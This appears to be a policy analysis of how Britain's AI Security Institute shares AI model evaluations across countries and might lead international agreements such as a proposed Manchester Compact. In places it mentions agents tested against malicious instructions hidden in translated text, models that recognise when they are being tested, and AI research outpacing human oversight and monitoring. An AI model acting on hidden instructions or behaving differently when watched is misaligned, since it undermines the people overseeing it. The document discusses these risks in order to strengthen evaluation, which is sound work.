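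Translation can make a model look safer than it is. In the leak tasks, the open model's safety score was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that studied the Farsi results found that the model often failed to use the translated tools. It probably failed to carry out malicious instructions hidden in Farsi text, rather than resisting them. The team expects the model's safety score to fall as its Farsi improves.

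Marking was also a problem. The report compared two AI judges with human markers on whether the agent had behaved safely. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The judges were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin. If a judge disagreed with people on 39 of the 156 tasks (25%) and was too lenient every time, a model with a true pass rate of 46% would appear to have one of 71%. If it was too strict as often as too lenient, the pass rate would stay at 46%, but many individual marks would be wrong.

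The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* noted that human reviewers also disagreed with each other about how to interpret answers, even within one language. In the agent exercise, one marker sometimes saw harm where another saw none. Some tasks were also ambiguous. For example, people could disagree about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. The French and Canadian chapters give different English pass rates for the closed model, 60% and 57.1%. The report doesn't explain the difference, but one team may have left out tasks that nobody could mark. For example, 89 passes is 57.1% of 156 tasks and 60.1% of 148.

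### Ways to share the work

If every institute tested every model, they would share fewer errors, and no government would have to trust another's results. But if six companies each released three major models a year, ten institutes would need to run a combined 180 sets of tests annually. Few companies would give ten governments access to an unreleased model in the weeks before launch, and most of the institutes wouldn't have enough staff to do the work.

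Each institute could instead specialise. The agent exercise already did this in part. Singapore led on fraud and leaks, Britain led on hacking, and Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks. CSIS expected that dividing up roles would save time and money. It would save staff time, but each company would still have to give every specialist access to every model. If the only institute testing for biological risks lost access to a company's models, nobody in the Network would test those models for such risks.

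The third option is for institutes to accept each other's results. If two institutes tested each of the 18 models and the other eight accepted their findings, the Network would need 36 sets of tests instead of 180. This is the best choice for severe risks, provided the two institutes build their tests separately, so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Each country could still test the released models in its own languages, which requires no special access.

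### What mutual acceptance would need

Governments already do something similar for security products, such as firewalls and smart cards, under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. A manufacturer gets a licensed laboratory to test its product against published requirements, and a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The other members accept the certificate without repeating the tests. Some members only accept certificates, including Britain, which used to issue them.

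The members trust each other's certificates because their experts periodically check how the other national bodies work. However, since 2014 the arrangement has mostly covered the less demanding levels of testing, and a country can refuse a certificate on national security grounds.

AI institutes could copy the peer checks and the limits, but certificates would suit them less well. A firewall's certificate covers a fixed version tested against a written list of requirements. Frontier models have no agreed list, and a company can change the model or its tools a week after the test. Common Criteria approval is also so slow that a company may have replaced the model by the time the certificate arrives.

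The institutes should accept each other's measurements and let each government judge the risk for itself. Britain might report that a model took over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. Japan could accept that figure and still decide that the risk to its own hospitals was higher or lower than Britain thought. For this to work, the report would have to state the exact model version, the settings, the number of attempts and the scoring method, and the other institutes would need access to the logs. The result should expire when the company changes the model substantially.

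Institutes would also have to show that they are competent. They could do this by repeating the pilot every year with a new model and a shared set of tasks, with each institute submitting its result before seeing the others'. Measurement laboratories routinely make such comparisons and commonly investigate differences of more than three standard errors. By that rule, the institutes would accept the pilot's corrected maths scores but investigate the reading scores to determine whether one of them had made a mistake or they had measured different things.

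The Network could start with the automated tests that its July guidance covers. Its members will have to agree on how to test agents before they can accept each other's agent test results.

### Secrets and unequal skill

Only four of the Network's ten members (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. AISI could probably explain a classified finding about weapons to the other three through existing channels, but Kenya or Japan might receive only the conclusion. The Canadian institute contributed *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) to the Network's discussions. The paper favours openness about a test's purpose and method. AISI's summary of it adds that evaluators should withhold dangerous material, such as working jailbreaks or questions about biological weapons.

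Keeping test questions secret is reasonable, but a government that can't see them has to trust whoever wrote them. It could send a specialist with the right clearance to watch the test. Where that isn't possible, it could supply some harmless questions of its own and check whether the testers got the expected results.

Confidentiality is a separate problem, because AISI's agreement with a developer may not allow it to pass results to nine other members, some of which have regulators that could act against the company. The Network has so far avoided this by using models that were already available and hiding which model got which score. Vij and colleagues name Mistral Large and Gemma 2 but call them Model A and Model B in the results. Hiding the names protects the companies in an exercise about methods, but a warning about a dangerous model would be useless if it didn't identify the model.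 The versions of the results that AISI agrees with each company in advance would have to include one that every member could receive.

The institutes also differ greatly in skill. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined public information on 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation. They call for tests that produce comparable evidence others can review. Their report comes from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, which is not a member of the Network.

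Institutes' expertise also varies by subject, so they should accept each other's results subject by subject. AISI is well qualified to measure a model's hacking ability, but Kenya's institute is a better judge of whether a fraudulent message in Kiswahili would fool anyone. An institute with few staff could follow the advice of its French counterpart, INESIA, to ask first what decision a test would change and to begin with cheap tests. Even a country that runs no tests needs a few people who can read the logs and tell when to reject another institute's result.

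## Advising other governments and leading international agreements

Most governments will never get an unreleased frontier model to test. Apollo Research wanted Britain's Taskforce to serve them as "leader and primary resource". The AI Security Institute (AISI) still describes its mission as equipping "governments", in the plural, with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Apollo's phrase covers four jobs: training and equipping new institutes, testing models for countries without access, writing scientific assessments that many governments can use, and drafting standards for diplomats to agree on. AISI has done much more of some of these jobs than others.

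### Training and equipping new institutes

A new institute needs secure computers, software for running tests, and staff who can tell when a test has failed to bring out what a model can do. AISI gives away much of the software. Its Engineering Playbook explains the five layers of its own testing platform, and AISI suggests that other organisations use them as a plan for "building their own AISI". A single researcher can also use just one component. An extra user costs AISI almost nothing, so it can help any country that has the computers and engineers to use the software.

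Judgement is harder to pass on than software. A government with five engineers could install the software and still not notice that a low token limit had made a strong model look weak. People learn to spot such errors by working alongside experienced testers, who are scarce. If AISI lent two people to each of ten governments for a year, it would lose a fifth of its staff of roughly 100.

AISI's recent partners are mostly countries with plenty of expertise of their own. In May 2026 AISI agreed with Australia's institute to collaborate on evaluation methods and share research findings, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security. In October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership they had first announced in May 2024. The St Kitts Nevis Observer republished their text, which has three parts:

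- The two governments will work on compatible standards for AI security and choose areas for future international ones.
- They will share more information, using Five Eyes intelligence channels for sensitive reports.
- Their specialists will regularly compare notes on new capabilities, risks and test methods, and the governments will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The text sets no budget or deadline, and its promise to explore staff exchanges doesn't commit either government to making any. Canada has strong AI researchers and its own institute, so the partnership is decent evidence that AISI can work with a peer, but not that it can help a government build an institute from nothing.

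### Testing for countries without access

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that he was opening AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries to help make frontier models safe. In its statement, 10 Downing Street did not say whether a foreign government could ask AISI for a particular test or who would pay for it.

Suppose Kenya wanted to know whether an unreleased model could help criminals defraud users of mobile payments. AISI would need access to the model, the developer's permission to send Kenya the results, and Kenyan specialists to write realistic messages and judge whether the model's answers would fool anyone. It would also have to decide whether Kenya's request mattered more than the British tests it would displace.

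Other governments already benefit from AISI's access without asking for anything. In an article arguing for British leadership, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, reports that AISI was the only body outside the United States that could judge the safety of Anthropic's Mythos model when the company first held it back. Any other government that wanted an independent opinion had to read AISI's. CEPA also reports that AISI found more than a dozen flaws in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. If so, the fixes also protected people in countries whose governments didn't know about the tests.

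AISI can more easily test open-weight models for other governments, because it needs nobody's permission to download them or share its findings. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking. But AISI and its partners appear to have chosen such tests themselves. Letting other governments request tests would be new, and AISI would need clear rules for deciding which requests to accept.

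### Shared scientific assessments

Internationally, AISI has been most successful at collecting evidence. In May 2024 it published the first *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a survey of research. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and AISI coordinated the participation of 30 countries. This work requires a respected chair, a wide range of contributors and a willingness to print disagreements, but it doesn't require access to secret models.

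The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew instead on two years of AISI's own tests. Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, called it the most robust public evidence from a government body on the pace of progress in the announcement by the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. The report offers foreign governments measurements they couldn't make themselves. But they have to take more of it on trust than they would a literature survey, whose sources they can look up, because they can't rerun secret tests.

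In a letter to Burnham published on 30 November, AISI combines its own evidence with figures from the companies. It claims that companies' use of AI to build their next models could greatly speed up progress as early as 2027. The prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times. AISI believes, with high uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to oversee and control them.

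The business magazine Inc. Russia summarised the evidence on AI's role in research at Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic, Claude models did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs AI agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At OpenAI's public prices, that work would have cost about twice the researchers' pay in September, excluding shares. Anthropic had not yet recorded a case of AI developing a new model entirely by itself.

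The letter warns that even partial automation is dangerous if people can't check the work. Based on OpenAI's figure, a researcher who did nothing but review the agents' work for eight hours would have about ten minutes for each hour of it, down from two hours at the start of the year. Companies may therefore use other AI systems to check the work, and a mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their best models internally for months before release, so governments may learn about a new ability late or not at all.

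These figures are weaker evidence about the speed of progress than they first appear. They mostly come from the companies, and the letter acknowledges this reliance on companies' own assessments. Twelve times as much agent work doesn't mean twelve times as many discoveries, since agents can spend hours on an experiment that produces no new knowledge. The letter also lists things that could slow progress, such as shortages of computing power and training data, and AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

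AISI has stronger evidence for its doubt that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. It has tested more than 30 frontier models and, according to CEPA, found major safety gaps in every leading one. AISI's hacking tests also support part of its argument about speed. ITPro reported that the length of task models could complete had been doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months. A foreign government could reasonably give these findings more weight than the companies' figures on automated research.

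### The Manchester Compact

Burnham used the letter on the day of its publication to argue for an international agreement. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27–28 November that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He proposed four guardrails:

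1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham also promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December. Inc. Russia reported that AISI planned voluntary standards on monitoring frontier models, making automated research transparent and managing risk. These are probably the same standards.

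Diplomats can quickly agree that independent experts should check developers, but someone then has to specify which records the experts may see, how early they get the model and what happens if a company refuses. AISI's testing experience helps with these details, but it also needs negotiators who know what wording other governments can accept. Britain has had some success with broad principles, since the United States and China both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. The International Network of institutes, which Britain coordinates, has agreed on technical guidance. Neither the declaration nor the guidance is binding, and AISI has yet to turn a technical standard into a commitment between governments.

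Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until the summit to act. If models' hacking ability keeps growing at the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the tasks they can complete will grow nearly sixfold between his announcement and the Manchester meeting. A compact that named particular tests or scores could be out of date before leaders signed it. It would be safer for leaders to agree on duties, such as reporting serious incidents, and let the institutes revise the technical details every few months.

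The United States may be a bigger obstacle than the timetable. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that Washington would press members not to create new oversight bodies. The G20 works by consensus, so one member can block a text. Citing a Politico analysis, Enikos reported in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* that Burnham would probably avoid any major move in Miami and begin private talks instead. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions described something like a "coalition of the willing", in which some countries go ahead without waiting for the rest.

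A coalition without the United States and China could agree faster, but it would leave out the governments with the most power over leading developers. One compromise would be a compact that has existing institutes do the checking instead of creating a new body. This would avoid the most direct conflict with Washington's request, though American officials might still object to foreigners inspecting American companies.

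Britain also intends to put international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This could spare companies from having to comply with a British rule that a global one soon replaces. But it weakens Britain's position in the talks, because Burnham would be asking other countries to guarantee independent checks that British law doesn't require. In September the former Cabinet Office minister Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A treaty would bind governments more firmly, but negotiating and ratifying one would probably take longer than the year Burnham has.

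### Can a country without major developers lead?

The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) pointed out that Britain can't compete with the United States or China in computing power or number of developers. A government that relied on AISI for tests would therefore also rely on American companies and the White House. During the 17-day interruption of September and October, AISI couldn't have promised anyone a timely test of Anthropic's newest model. CEPA quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, as calling its partnership with the US government "very robust" because of the Five Eyes alliance. The White House's request to withhold models from AISI casts doubt on that description.

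Supporters reply that having no champion to protect makes Britain more credible. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker". Britain can get the major AI companies to attend its events. On 4 December executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon came to Buckingham Palace for the launch of King Charles's principles for AI, although The National noted that the principles aren't meant to shape regulation. Britain also wants investment from these companies, so it isn't entirely neutral.

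The journalist Tom Ough, cited in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, suggests that Britain could gain influence by building on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres. More computing power would let AISI run more tests, but it wouldn't give it access to unreleased American models, and the data centres could take years to build. So for the 2027 talks, Britain will have to rely mainly on expertise and goodwill.

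### Competing standards

CEPA warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests if every government writes its own standards. Japan leads a G7 project on AI safety, the EU hopes its AI Act will become a "global benchmark", and the United States runs evaluations through two separate channels. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a forum led by the United States, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported an American standards body. American companies may well find an American forum easier to influence, but they also have a practical complaint that writing a different incident report for each of five governments would take engineers away from stopping the incident.

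Compatible standards would solve much of this without making every country's rules identical. Governments could agree on one basic report that lists the model version, the time, the harm and the company's response, and each could add a few questions of its own. The British and Canadian plan for compatible standards could be a small trial of this. But governments shouldn't all use the same test questions, because companies could train their models on them.

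### Who gets a say

An agreement drafted by Britain and its allies may not win much support elsewhere. In May 2026, specialists at a RUSI event called for participation beyond Western institutions. The Network includes Kenya and Singapore but not China, India or Brazil. The G20 includes all three, which makes it a better place for a political agreement. However, most poorer countries can influence the G20 only indirectly, for example through the African Union.

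A competent measurement is correct whoever makes it, which partly answers this objection. A model that takes over a simulated network in London would do the same in Nairobi. But governments also choose which dangers to measure, and their priorities differ. The Chinese-led report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh ranks criminal misuse, threats to reliable information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing risks. AISI's remit has centred on security since 2025. If AISI's priorities became the world's, a government more worried about fake election news than about weapons could reasonably feel ignored. Such governments should therefore help choose the risks as well as comment on the draft.

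China's absence from the Network is harder to deal with. Britain can't share secret tests for biological weapons with China, and the Network's members would struggle to discuss them with a Chinese institute present. However, an agreement without China would do little about dangerous open-weight models from Chinese companies, which anyone can download. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the US and China are moving further apart. A narrow channel for warnings would be more realistic than Chinese membership of the Network. Bradley told CEPA that he could imagine sharing a warning with China about a catastrophic risk, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

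### Rival centres

Several other bodies already do part of what Apollo wanted from a British hub, and some do it for a wider group of countries.

| Centre | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Legal powers to demand access and fine companies | Powers depend on a company wanting to sell in the EU |
| Singapore's exchange | A research agenda with American and Chinese contributors | Contributors don't speak for their governments |
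| Chinese institutes | Expertise close to China's developers; proposals for coordinated testing | Outside the Network; little trust on secret matters |
| United Nations | The widest membership and a scientific panel | Slow agreement; no access to unreleased models |

Singapore has done best at bringing the two sides together. In May 2026 it hosted a scientific exchange that led to a shared list of research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, and of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. The contributors agreed, for example, on the need for tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested, and for safeguards that people can't easily strip from open-weight models.

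The agreement was easier to reach because it concerned research. Casper and Mindermann call it a scientific consensus, "not a policy document", and the contributors took part as individuals. Casper and Mindermann also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents if developers had had stronger reasons to use them. A list of research priorities can't give developers those reasons, so governments need to follow up Singapore's process with rules or pledges.

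Zeng, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge University, call for coordinated testing, checks on developers' promises, joint responses to incidents and wider international access to testing tools. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they studied had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Much of what they propose resembles Burnham's guardrails, so China and Britain might well agree on the principles, but they would find it much harder to agree on who may inspect a Chinese developer. Their report does not represent the Chinese government's position.

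The UN's scientific panel on AI has published its own principles and standards, according to CEPA. Governments also use UN meetings to gather signatures. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a new Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the General Assembly on 21 September. Canada evidently sees no need to choose one leader, since one of its ministers had convened like-minded countries to discuss AI safety three days earlier, and it renewed its partnership with Britain in October.

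### One leading hub or several

One leading hub would make good use of scarce experts and give companies a single place to send an unreleased model. AISI is the strongest candidate outside the United States. In May 2026 The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reported that AISI's work was becoming a blueprint for other governments. At the time, the White House was considering model-vetting rules that partly resembled AISI's approach. But if AISI succeeds at training other governments to do this work, they will gradually stop relying on it as their primary resource.

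Staff at regional hubs would know local languages and fraud methods, and could train neighbouring governments without everyone having to travel to London. The hubs would also make the system less vulnerable to one team's mistakes or a single political dispute. But five institutes with AISI's budget would cost about $400 million a year and compete for the same few specialists, and most would still not get models before release.

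The best way to divide the work between countries depends on the job. Singapore could lead training in South-East Asia and Kenya in East Africa, with AISI supplying the software and a few instructors. AISI and the EU's AI Office would be a useful pair for testing unreleased models. AISI depends on companies' consent while the EU has legal powers, so one may keep its access when the other loses it. Neither could be sure of getting a model that the US government had told a company not to share abroad.

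International scientific reports need an independent chair and contributors from countries that distrust each other, so AISI should help run them without controlling the conclusions. Bradley doubts that any single evaluator could set global standards, and governments would have good reason to resist standards they had no part in writing. AISI could work with Singapore, the EU and a G20 country outside the Network, such as India or Brazil, to draft the technical text for Manchester. China could comment on the draft through the G20 without joining the Network or seeing any secret tests.
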